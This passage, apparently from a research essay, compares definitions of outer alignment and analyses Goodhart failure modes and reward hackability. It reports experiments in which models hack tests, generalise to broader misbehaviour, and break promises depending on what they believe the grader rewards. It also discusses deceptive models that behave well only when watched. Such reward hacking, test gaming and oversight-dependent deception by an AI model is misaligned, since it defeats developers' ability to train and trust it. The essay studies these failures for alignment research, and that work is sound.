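Hubinger gave two reasons. The first is that objectives tend to outlast architectures and training methods. Imitative amplification, for example, is a language-modelling task, so he expected general progress in language modelling to improve it without any change to the objective. If later systems reach lower and lower losses on the same objective, its optimum shows where they are heading. The second reason is Goodhart's law.

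### Four ways for a measure to fail

Even if a loss works well for today's models, much stronger models trained on it will reach a lower loss, and a low loss may then no longer indicate good behaviour. A standard taxonomy lists four ways this can happen.

| Kind of failure | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example in the paperclip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score partly picks the largest error | The owner tries 100 controllers for a day each and keeps the one with the highest count, which was partly lucky |
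| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values | More clips are better up to the 1,000 on order, and worse after that |
| Causal | The measure and the goal share a cause, so raising the measure directly doesn't help the goal | The machine is noisy on productive days, so the owner rewards noise and gets only noise |
| Adversarial | Something with a different goal exploits the measure | A controller with another aim works properly only while the owner is counting |

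Hubinger thought that an aligned optimum almost entirely rules out extremal and causal Goodhart failures, because the link between a low loss and good behaviour then holds even at the lowest possible loss. Regressional and adversarial failures can't occur at the optimum, but they can occur on the way there. A model may learn an easier goal that usually goes with a low loss, like the agent that headed for red things in mazes with red doors. Hubinger counted this as a regressional failure and deceptive alignment as an adversarial one. He therefore claimed only that an aligned optimum makes Goodhart's law less likely to cause trouble.

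Even so, his claim about extremal failures seems too strong. A loss may track the goal for today's models and at the optimum, but not in between. For example, the factory owner's third loss is the distance from the order plus one point for each metre of heating pipe melted. Suppose a weak controller can use only the scrap wire on the floor. It makes 900 clips, for a loss of 100. A better controller fills the order by melting 50 metres of pipe, for a loss of 50. An even better one fills it with wire from the stockroom, for a loss of 0.

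The loss falls at every step, but the second controller wrecks the heating. This happens without luck or deception, because the loss penalizes 100 missing clips more than 50 metres of melted pipe, a ranking the owner would reject. The error makes no difference at the optimum, where a controller can fill the order without melting anything, but it matters for any controller that has to choose between missing clips and melted pipe.

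### Passing at 0 and failing at 0.01

An objective can therefore be safe at its optimum without being safe at the level that training reaches. The reverse can happen too. Suppose two companies use different objectives, and each defines the loss as the share of deployment cases recorded as mistakes. On the second objective, a model can reach a loss of exactly 0 only by tampering with the records.

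| Loss | Model trained on the first objective | Model trained on the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aligned | Tampers with the records |
| 0.01 | Deceptive | Aligned |
| 0.2 | Clumsy but harmless | Clumsy but harmless |

The first objective passes Hubinger's test and the second fails. But if both companies stop training at 0.01, the company using the first objective has a deceptive model and the other has an aligned one.

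More training may not help the first company. If its model misbehaves only in deployment, its loss on the training data is already 0, and gradient descent has no error to correct. A stricter test, requiring every model within 0.05 of the optimum to be aligned, would catch the deceptive model. But it would also reject the second objective, which gives a good result in this case.

Requiring safety at every level of capability would, read literally, mean that every model with a loss of 0.01 must be aligned, every model with a loss of 0.2 must be aligned, and so on. That covers every possible model, so no loss function could meet the requirement.

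The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of mistakes allowed. Suppose the railway-crossing controller meets ten equally common situations and positions the barrier either rightly or wrongly in each. One policy makes no mistakes, 10 make exactly one, and 45 make exactly two. If a mistake is deadly in only one of the situations, then 1 of the 10 policies with one mistake is deadly, and so are 9 of the 45 with two.

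A deceptive model can have a very low loss and still be highly dangerous, because it makes its mistakes selectively, in situations where they serve its own goal. If its mistakes were random, the danger would shrink in proportion to the loss.

The optimum has an advantage that Hubinger's Goodhart argument doesn't mention. Once the data and the class of models are chosen, the loss determines which models are optimal, and those are the ones people have to examine. At any higher loss there are many models, and people also need to know which of them training would produce. That depends on the architecture and the training method, and Hubinger wanted to leave both out.

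### Designing a train for the speed of light

Ngo thinks that people pay too much attention to optima. In the 2022 interview on AXRP, he compared some work on ideally rational agents to designing a train by thinking about what happens when it approaches the speed of light. Relativity would dominate the design at that speed, but engineers can ignore it for any train they will actually build. Ngo was criticising the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's style of theory, and Hutter's AIXI in particular, rather than Hubinger's definition. But the comparison also applies to the definition, because it judges a loss by an optimum that training does not reach.

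Ngo wrote in his report *AGI Safety from First Principles* that the objective function is the most powerful tool developers have, but that its power comes from how samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations. He concluded that developers should worry less about its extreme optima.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, put the opposite case to him. If Filan can think of a strategy that an optimal system would use, such as manipulating people, then a system more capable than Filan at achieving goals should be able to think of it too. If the strategy would help the system do whatever training selects for, there is some selection pressure towards using it. On this argument, the concern applies even to systems far from optimal, as long as they are about as clever as the people worrying about them.

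Ngo answered that the important question is whether the system would want to do something people object to. He said that gradient descent on many data points shapes the system's motives in a messy way, and compared this with his own case. He can reason about which future AI systems people should build, but his choice depends on gut instincts that evolution and childhood gave him. Filan summarized this as the view that a system with bad desires would do better on the objective, but training never goes far enough to produce those desires. Ngo agreed and gave the example of dogs. In some abstract sense, selective breeding gives dogs an incentive to take over the world, but it hasn't pushed their motives in that direction. He hoped the same might be true of AI systems, even ones significantly more intelligent than people.

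The example of dogs is weaker than it looks, because no dog can think of taking over the world. It shows that selection doesn't produce a strategy beyond an animal's abilities, but Filan was asking about systems capable of such a strategy. Ngo's point about motives is better. A model may represent a strategy that would raise its score but have no tendency to use it, if training never rewarded that strategy or anything like it.

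How often training rewards a strategy depends partly on how long training lasts. Suppose a model tries to tamper with its score in one episode out of a million, and the tampering works. In 10,000 episodes, the chance that it tampers even once is about 1%. In 100 million episodes, it would tamper about 100 times at that rate, and each success leads to an update that makes tampering more likely. So Ngo's hope is more reasonable for a short training run than for a very long one, unless something else prevents the first success.

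### A chisel need not look like the statue

Turner objects to the idea that a loss should describe the goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a loss to a chisel, which can shape a statue without resembling it. On his view, a loss is a tool for changing a network, and what matters is the network that results.

One of his examples is a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. At first the trainer gives it a treat just for lifting its front paws off the ground. This reward works well as a step in training, even though it misdescribes what the trainer wants and a dog that performed optimally on it might do nothing but lift its paws.

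The mathematics of training supports part of this view. Each batch of examples produces an update, which also changes how the network behaves in situations outside the batch. The network never receives the loss function itself. Turner points out that an engineer could overwrite the reward function between updates and restore it before the next one, and the resulting network would be the same. So the scores a loss would give in situations that never come up in training have no effect on the model, as with Alice's reward for lava.

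This changes how one judges a crude objective, such as rewarding an AI whenever it makes someone smile. The optimal policy for this objective is to paralyse people's faces into smiles, as in Bostrom's example. Turner replies that the scheme is doomed only if every likely sequence of updates fails to produce an AI that cares about people, and he doesn't think it's clear that they all would. He doesn't recommend the scheme, but he objects that researchers design much more complicated objectives when they can't yet predict what this simple one would do.

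He also uses humans as an example. People's values grow out of what the brain's reward system reinforces, but most people don't devote their lives to stimulating that system. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising his future reward. Turner concludes that human values came from a failure of inner alignment, and that insisting on avoiding such failures rules out the only process known to have produced values like ours.

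But another of Turner's examples supports both sides of the argument. Doctors put an electrode in a woman's brain to relieve chronic pain, and gave her a device to control it. The stimulation also gave her intense pleasure, and over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene to spend whole days pressing the button. Turner uses the case to show that the human reward system would fail a test like Hubinger's, and that it is good that people don't optimise it. The case also shows that a bad optimum can start to matter once someone gets easy access to it. An AI system may be given such access, or find it, after its developers have finished checking its behaviour.

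In reinforcement learning, an agent's own behavior can also keep it from reaching the optimum because, as Turner notes, its future training data depend on its present policy. Similarly, a person who likes sweets and refuses ever to see a dentist never receives any rewards a visit would bring, so those rewards never change their habits. Two agents with the same reward function can therefore settle into different policies, and neither has to be optimal.

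Turner accepts that thinking about the optimum is sometimes enough. In chess, the whole board is visible and the rules define a win exactly, so developers can reward winning and leave the rest to training. For harder goals, he wants a theory of how updates shape a network, but he doubts that a precise one will arrive in time. A reviewer of the essay accepted the comparison with a chisel but drew the opposite conclusion, that if the loss doesn't determine what the AI ends up wanting, developers have even less control than they thought. The reviewer seems at least partly right. Turner's argument removes one reason for pessimism, that every objective has a terrible optimum, but developers must still predict the effects of training, which may be harder than working out an optimum.

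### The same answers, different models

Experiments can test how much the loss leaves undetermined. In an early example, an agent trained on the game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin. Højmark and colleagues credit this finding to Langosco and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). If we judge optimality on levels where the coin isn't on the right, only going for the coin is optimal, so this optimum was a poor guide to what training produced.

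The coin was always in the same place, so the training data couldn't separate the two habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) ruled out this explanation by drawing the training and test problems from the same distribution. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by hacking, which meant writing code that treats that one input as a special case.

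They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then threw out every hack, using another language model as a judge and checking many of the answers by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it. Finally, they trained the model on these solutions in two ways, with the instruction to cheat either kept in the training data or left out.

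Training with the instruction reduced hacking, while training without it increased hacking even though every final answer in the data was honest. The reasoning in the data may explain the increase. The model mentioned the test cases in half of it and stated an intention to pass them in 32%, even though it then wrote an honest solution. The model seems to have learned to think about passing tests when given an ordinary request, and sometimes it went on to cheat.

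The optimal model here would reproduce the training data perfectly and so would never hack, because the data contain no hacks. Training on the data nevertheless made the model hack more. A commenter predicted that much longer training would reduce the hacking again, perhaps to zero. If so, the optimum would be a good guide to the model's behaviour only late in training.

Another reason for caution is that Azarbal and colleagues found the effect in one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice variant. When they trained other models on the same data, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, it still ended higher than after training with the instruction kept. They also hadn't tried training on the answers without the reasoning. Turner presented the result as a success for his view that rewards reinforce whatever computation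 led to them. Another commenter replied that the experiment shows training reinforces the reasoning a model writes down, which is a weaker claim than one about its hidden computation.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows with exact arithmetic how the reward can leave other traits open. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers kept the rewards fixed in a toy model and changed only which answers carried a certain trait. The reward followed the same course every time, but the trait didn't. Let $s$ be how strongly an answer shows the trait, $T_t$ its average level after $t$ updates, and $\omega_t$ the factor by which the next update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

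$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

The trait spreads if the answers that training favours tend to have it, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. Suppose a model gives four answers equally often, two of them correct, and an update raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 100% by doubling the probability of each and eliminating the wrong ones. If both correct answers flatter the user and the wrong ones don't, flattery also rises from 50% to 100%. If one correct answer and one wrong answer flatter the user, flattery stays at 50%.

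### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses this freedom. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on coding problems whose solutions all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. Ordinary training on this data produced a model that cheated. They then added an instruction to each training problem asking for code that works only on the given test, and tested the trained model without it.

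The model trained this way cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, although every example it had learned from was a cheat. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write in C#, helped much less. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to cheat when asked and still picked up useful skills, such as writing valid code.

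The method also worked on restaurant reviews, where the training data wrongly linked any mention of ambiance with a high rating. It reduced flattery in a mathematics task and abuse in online arguments. But it can be fragile. In the mathematics task, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The training also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to. Preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training.

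The optimum is still relevant to these results. Both versions train on the same solutions with the same kind of loss, but adding the instruction changes the inputs, which changes the optimum. The optimal model cheats on ordinary requests when trained without the instruction, but when the instruction is included, it cheats when asked to and the loss doesn't score its behaviour on ordinary requests. The optimum is a good reason to reject the first version, but we can't use it to predict how well the second will behave, because that depends on what the model was like before this training and how it generalises.

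Problems can also go unnoticed in behaviour that isn't scored. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They told the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and it then behaved better in standard tests. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including harmless ones, so the bad behaviour had become harder to find.

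Højmark and colleagues cite a similar result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Hubinger's test would have rejected the flawed rewards, since models could score well on them by hacking. But it would not have predicted the wider misbehaviour, because a model that hacked its coding tasks and behaved perfectly everywhere else would have earned just as much reward.

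### How close does training get?

Many of these objections would be much weaker if trained models ended up close to the optimum. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measures how far from it training ends in one case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human ratings. They usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The optimum then balances a high score against a small change, and a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change.

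The researchers raised the reward for two kinds of formatting and trained for 400 steps at three values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$, with matching runs that used unchanged rewards. At the optimum, the response to this change should be proportional to $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ should double it. In the experiment, halving $\beta$ increased the final response by only about 38%.

The use of formatting levelled off, which wouldn't happen if only the updates mattered and the optimum had no influence. But it levelled off below the optimum, so in this case the optimum correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The researchers suggest that the training procedure contains a hidden penalty of its own, on top of $\beta$. In another test, they found such a penalty after raising a reward, but not after cutting one.

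A loss that pushes a model in the right direction can be valuable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by naming the features that determined them, a task in which each explanation could be scored exactly. Training on the exact score for 150 steps raised the model's average from 0.731 to 0.871 on new cases. The paper then tried flawed scores, one of which measured only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Trained on that score, the model learned to pad its list, in one case naming eight features when three would do. Hubinger's test would have caught this flaw, because a padded list gets full marks under that score.

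The same paper shows a failure that has little to do with the optimum. When the reward depended only on the final outcome, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from, and its true score drifted down to 0.714. An objective with a good optimum can still be useless if the model almost never does well enough to receive a signal.

### More training, and more varied training

Ngo said in the AXRP interview that future systems will probably fall between a system guided purely by its reward function and a policy that was trained on rewards but makes no reference to them. The optimum is a better guide to the first kind, because a model that actively searches for ways to score well is more likely to find the flaws in its reward than one with a collection of useful habits.

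Højmark and colleagues' study of reward-seeking suggests that reinforcement learning can push models in this direction. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

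| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Both copies of the early version broke the promise far less often than before they had seen any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The researchers also averaged results over 14 coding evaluations that used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers, while their choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

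This supports Filan against Ngo to some extent. With more training, the models acted more like a system trying to get a high score, and not just like one whose habits happened to earn it. This change also makes the second company's objective, which a model could satisfy perfectly only by tampering with the records, look more dangerous than the aligned model at 0.01 suggests. But it doesn't show that these models were close to optimal, or that they would use every strategy an optimal policy would.

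More varied training may have a similar effect. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking outweighs habits that earn rewards without aiming at them. A made-up example shows the basic reason. Suppose reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of an ordinary habit, and each success increases a strategy's weight by 10%. If each strategy succeeds 100 times in a single environment, both grow by the same factor, and reward-seeking is still a thousand times weaker. If the 100 successes are instead spread over ten environments that each need a different habit, each habit succeeds only 10 times, but reward-seeking works everywhere and succeeds 100 times. It ends up with about five times the weight of any single habit.

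In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. It is still a hypothesis that real training behaves the same way.

If it does, that is a problem, because varied training is also the standard remedy for failures like the one in CoinRun. Putting the coin in different places teaches an agent that running to the right isn't enough. But it doesn't distinguish a model whose goal is the task from one whose goal is a high score, since both will go for the coin. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about aligned and reward-seeking models in general, arguing that training can't penalise a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

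But doing what the user wants also works in every environment where the grader rewards the right thing, so variety alone would favour both that strategy and reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains an advantage in environments where a grading error lets a model score higher by doing something the user doesn't want. An optimal policy would misbehave in those same environments, and developers can look for them before training starts.

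## What other definitions have been proposed, and how do their verdicts differ?

Developers who look for grading errors before training can look only in the environments they plan to train in. Some rival definitions of outer alignment go no further than those environments. In the comments on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, the reader who raised the example of lava, apparently Shah, suggested these two:

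- outer alignment: "the reward function incentivizes good behavior on the training distribution"
- inner alignment, or robustness: the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution

Only inner alignment then matters in its own right. Outer alignment makes inner alignment easier to achieve, but developers wouldn't need it if they found another way to get a policy that behaves well in deployment.

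Shah's definition of outer alignment works only alongside his definition of inner alignment. If it were paired with Hubinger's general definition of inner alignment, neither definition would classify the robot that walks into lava as misaligned. Shah's definition of inner alignment does classify the robot as misaligned, because that definition refers to good behaviour rather than to the reward.

Shah also offered a variant in which outer alignment is good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment is behaviour in deployment that isn't catastrophic. An outer-aligned system is then useful, and an inner-aligned one is safe. But the variant no longer refers to the reward, so developers can't use it to choose between two objectives before training. A controller rewarded for making paperclips would count as outer aligned as long as it was too weak to do more than make the number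 ordered.

Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, compared policies without mentioning an optimum. For reinforcement learning, he wrote, an objective is outer aligned if some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. If $J_{\text{train}}$ is the average reward in training, there must be an aligned policy $\pi$ with

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) > J_{\text{train}}(\pi') \quad \text{for every unaligned policy } \pi'.$$

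When an optimal policy exists, Hilton's wording is equivalent to requiring every policy that is optimal in training to be aligned. The two conditions can differ when there is no optimum. If the number of possible paperclips is unlimited, then however many an acceptable policy makes, some unacceptable policy makes more, so the objective fails under Hilton's wording. In the stopping problem with an owner who is content with any day, no policy is unaligned, so the objective passes. Both verdicts seem right. Under Hubinger's wording, the paperclip objective passes vacuously because no policy is optimal. Adding a requirement that an optimum exist would make the harmless stopping problem fail. Hilton offered his wording as an informal restatement, but it avoids both problems.

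Hilton's definition is weak because it measures reward only on the training distribution. A reader replied that many policies achieve any given training loss, some of them good and some bad. For each aligned policy there is usually an unaligned one that gets the same average reward because it acts identically in training, but does harm elsewhere. No objective then meets the definition unless training covers every situation that matters. If "aligned" refers only to conduct in training, the condition becomes about as lenient as Shah's. Hilton answered that he hadn't meant to play down robustness. One could keep his inequality but measure the reward on deployment data, which would give a test close to Hubinger's without the vacuous pass.

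### One good optimum

Another commenter on Wentworth's post, apparently Adam Shimi, thought it "pretty much impossible" to find an objective whose optimal policies are all aligned. He suggested that an objective is good enough if at least one optimal model is aligned. On his view, developers should change the objective if no optimal model is aligned, and change the data if an aligned one exists but training leads to a different optimal model.

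His example was a set of mazes in which every exit door is red during training, while some later mazes have exits of other colours. He compared a reward of 1 for reaching the exit with a reward of 1 for reaching a red object. He classed the reward for red objects as an outer alignment failure. The reward for exits was outer aligned, though an agent trained on it might still learn to go to red things. Suppose a later maze has a blue exit and a red vase:

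| Agent | Either reward, in training | Reward for exits, later maze | Reward for red objects, later maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for exits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads for red things | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In training, both agents earn 1 under both rewards. A definition based only on rewards received in training therefore can't distinguish the two objectives, and Shimi's verdicts depend on counting the later mazes. They also depend on the vase being in those mazes, because if a later maze has a blue exit and nothing red, the reward for red objects gives every agent 0, and the agent that heads for the exit is then optimal too.

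If the definition requires only that at least one optimal policy be aligned, objectives that give developers very little help still qualify. The constant loss qualifies, and so does the factory owner's second loss, the distance from the order, because one of its two optimal policies is to fill the order from the wire in stock. Shimi himself found it counterintuitive that, under this definition, the best fix for an inner alignment failure may be a new objective, since finding data that steer training towards the aligned optimum may be harder than switching to another aligned objective whose optimum is easier to find.

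### Doing without the optimal policy

Hubinger later defined outer alignment without mentioning optimal performance. The definition is part of his framework of training stories, in which developers describe the model they hope to get (the training goal) and explain why training should produce it (the training rationale). As Turner quotes him in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss for which "a model that optimizes for that loss" would be a desirable training goal. Inner alignment is the problem of constructing a training rationale that results in such a model.

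This formalizes what Hubinger said loosely in his 2020 interview. It avoids the problem of missing optima, because a model can pursue paperclips even if there is no largest possible number of them. But it can give different verdicts from the 2020 definition. A model that answers every question exactly as HCH would performs optimally on each question of the imitation task, and it may be harmless. A model that aimed for low imitation loss might try to make people easier to imitate. Imitative amplification could therefore count as outer aligned under the 2020 definition but not under the later one.

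Turner doubts that anyone should want a model of this kind, even for a loss that looks right. He imagines an agent that cares only about toasters, in a world arranged so that it can get them only by making diamonds. It will make diamonds until it finds a way around the arrangement. Similarly, an agent that cares about high scores for diamond-making will make diamonds until it finds another way to score highly. The designers then have to stop their own system from using its intelligence to exploit their scoring rule. Turner would rather train an agent to care about diamonds directly. He objects more to trying to build such a score-seeking model than to the definition's wording, and his objection depends on whether training can make an agent care about diamonds without an accurate score.

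Byrnes also defines outer alignment by the reward function, but he judges the rewards moment by moment. In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, he calls an AI outer aligned if its reward function gives higher rewards when the AI is satisfying the designer's intentions than when it isn't. The AI is inner aligned if its value function, the learned part that predicts how much reward a plan will bring, predicts correctly. An AI with both properties tries to do whatever its designer intended.

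The definition suits the systems Byrnes studies, which would learn throughout their lives as brains do, with the reward and the value function as separate parts. It needs no optimal policy, so it applies to an agent that is nowhere near one. But it has several awkward consequences:

- A designer may reward curiosity because it helps an AI learn. Curiosity isn't what the designer ultimately wants, so a useful reward counts as a departure from outer alignment.
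- An AI may work out, correctly, that breaking into its own reward system would bring a high reward. Its value function has become more accurate, so its inner alignment has improved, although no designer would want the change.
- The distinction sometimes breaks down when the reward depends on the AI's thoughts as well as its behaviour.

The last is a serious limitation by Byrnes's own standards, because his distinction is clearest for rewards based only on behaviour, and he believes these always lead to badly misaligned systems of this type. One reader suggested that the part of the AI that generates plans might contain an optimiser clever enough to fool the value function, even if the value function had predicted rewards well until then. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely because designers would build that part to model the world, not to search through arbitrary programs.

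Ngo roughly describes outer alignment as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, but he gives several refinements in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. The simplest applies to a trained policy in a new environment. If the policy behaves competently but undesirably, the failure is outer if the original reward function would give that behavior a high score, and inner if it would give a low one. Incompetent behavior is a separate kind of failure.

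When the new environment is very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it. Ngo therefore also classifies failures by their cause. Outer failures come mainly from incorrect rewards in training, and inner failures from inductive biases. He suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. For example, if correcting ten mistaken ratings out of a million would have prevented it, the failure is clearly outer.

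This makes outer alignment a matter of degree, and the boundary between inner and outer failures moves as technology improves. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activity, many inner failures will count as outer ones, because the developers failed to penalise the right activity. Ngo considers this an advantage, because developers can see more clearly how to fix an outer failure. He puts reward tampering in a third category, since neither label quite fits it. For systems that keep learning after deployment, he asks whether better feedback could have changed the system's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe.

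### A proxy that never misleads

A reward can have a good optimum and still mislead on the way there, as the factory owner's third loss did when it preferred melted pipes to missing clips. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a condition that covers the whole route. They compare the true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, which developers optimise. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ be a policy's expected totals under each. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

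$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, so any policy change that raises the proxy reward leaves the true reward the same or higher, wherever training starts and whenever it stops.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. In this house, a designer can safely leave rooms out of the proxy if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room included.

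Randomness destroys even this modest freedom. Compare two policies under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic every day | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen every day, and the attic on a coin toss | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The proxy ranks the attic-every-day policy higher and the owner prefers the other policy, so the pair is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies in a finite MDP, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

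The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. One policy must be best under both rewards, since otherwise they would rank a best policy for one and a best policy for the other in opposite orders. By the same argument, some policy must be worst under both. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst with probability $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the score of $\pi_\lambda$ under each reward passes through every possible value.

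Now take any policy $\pi$. Under the proxy it ties with $\pi_\alpha$ for some $\alpha$, and under the true reward with $\pi_\beta$ for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, any $\delta$ between them gives a policy $\pi_\delta$ that beats $\pi$ on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The same happens in reverse if $\alpha$ is larger. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and therefore

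$$J_{\text{proxy}} = a\,J_{\text{true}} + b \quad\text{with } a > 0.$$

This is the match up to scale and offset that Hubinger had thought nearly impossible to achieve when he wrote the January 2020 definition.

A memoryless policy can't toss a coin once and stick to the result. In a corridor, it can only choose left or right afresh at each step. For these policies, the proof uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards, so each reward function has a single direction in the space of visit counts along which value increases fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step increases value under one and decreases it under the other. When the policies' visit counts fill a region of the space, however small, some pair of policies differs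 by such a step.

Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because the policies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum also fill a region. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. But a finite set of policies may not contain a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse its ranking of two policies gives such a proxy. It ranks those two policies equally but reverses no ranking, so it is unhackable.

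A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the result applies to the set of all of them. There can still be very little freedom in choosing a proxy. In one MDP with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and a proxy that ties some of them but otherwise keeps their true order can tie only one pair without becoming constant.

Neither unhackability nor Hubinger's condition implies the other. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, but it fails Hubinger's condition because harmful policies are also optimal under it. The factory owner's third loss meets the condition but is hackable if the owner would rather be 100 clips short than lose 50 metres of pipe.

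Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy can count as hackable because of one policy that scores low on the proxy but would do a great deal of good, even if training would almost never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and suggest ignoring small losses of true reward or weighting pairs of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order by how likely training is to encounter them.

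*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", arguing that only a rescaled copy of the true reward is unhackable. That is roughly correct for the set of all stochastic policies but not for finite sets of policies. The paper instead proposes a threshold: reward hacking occurs when optimising a reasonable proxy pushes the true reward below some level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "canonical" and applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a learned reward. This condition is much easier to meet, but it guarantees only that a gain in learned reward over the reference policy doesn't come with a loss of true reward.

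### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four objectives. The paperclip objective counts clips. The maze objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and every exit is red in training. The lava objective gives +100 for lava, which appears only in deployment. In the last column, the objective is right in every situation, but the trained model behaves well only in training. "Passes" means the objective counts as outer aligned.

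| Definition | Paperclips | Red exits | Lava | Good only in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, November 2020: every optimal model is aligned, on all data it meets | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Wentworth: every policy optimal in training is aligned in deployment | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shah: the reward encourages good behaviour in training | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
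| Shah's variant: the trained policy behaves well in training | Depends on the policy | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hilton: an aligned policy beats every unaligned one in training, with conduct in deployment counting | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shimi: at least one optimal model is aligned, with deployment data counting | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Hubinger, later: a model that optimises for the loss is desirable | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
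| Byrnes: the reward agrees with the designer's intentions | Fails | Passes | Passes, unless the robot meets lava while learning | Passes |
| Ngo, by cause: incorrect training rewards are not to blame | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Skalse and colleagues: a gain on the proxy never lowers the true reward | Fails | Passes | Fails on maps with lava | Passes |

The paperclip objective fails under almost every definition because it rewards the wrong thing in both training and deployment. But it can pass under Shah's variant, which evaluates a trained policy, because a weak policy may do no harm.

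Every objective in the table fails Wentworth's and Hilton's definitions, including the one that is right in every situation, because a policy can score perfectly in training and still go wrong later. The definitions are useful for judging an objective together with its training data, but not for showing that the objective itself is sound.

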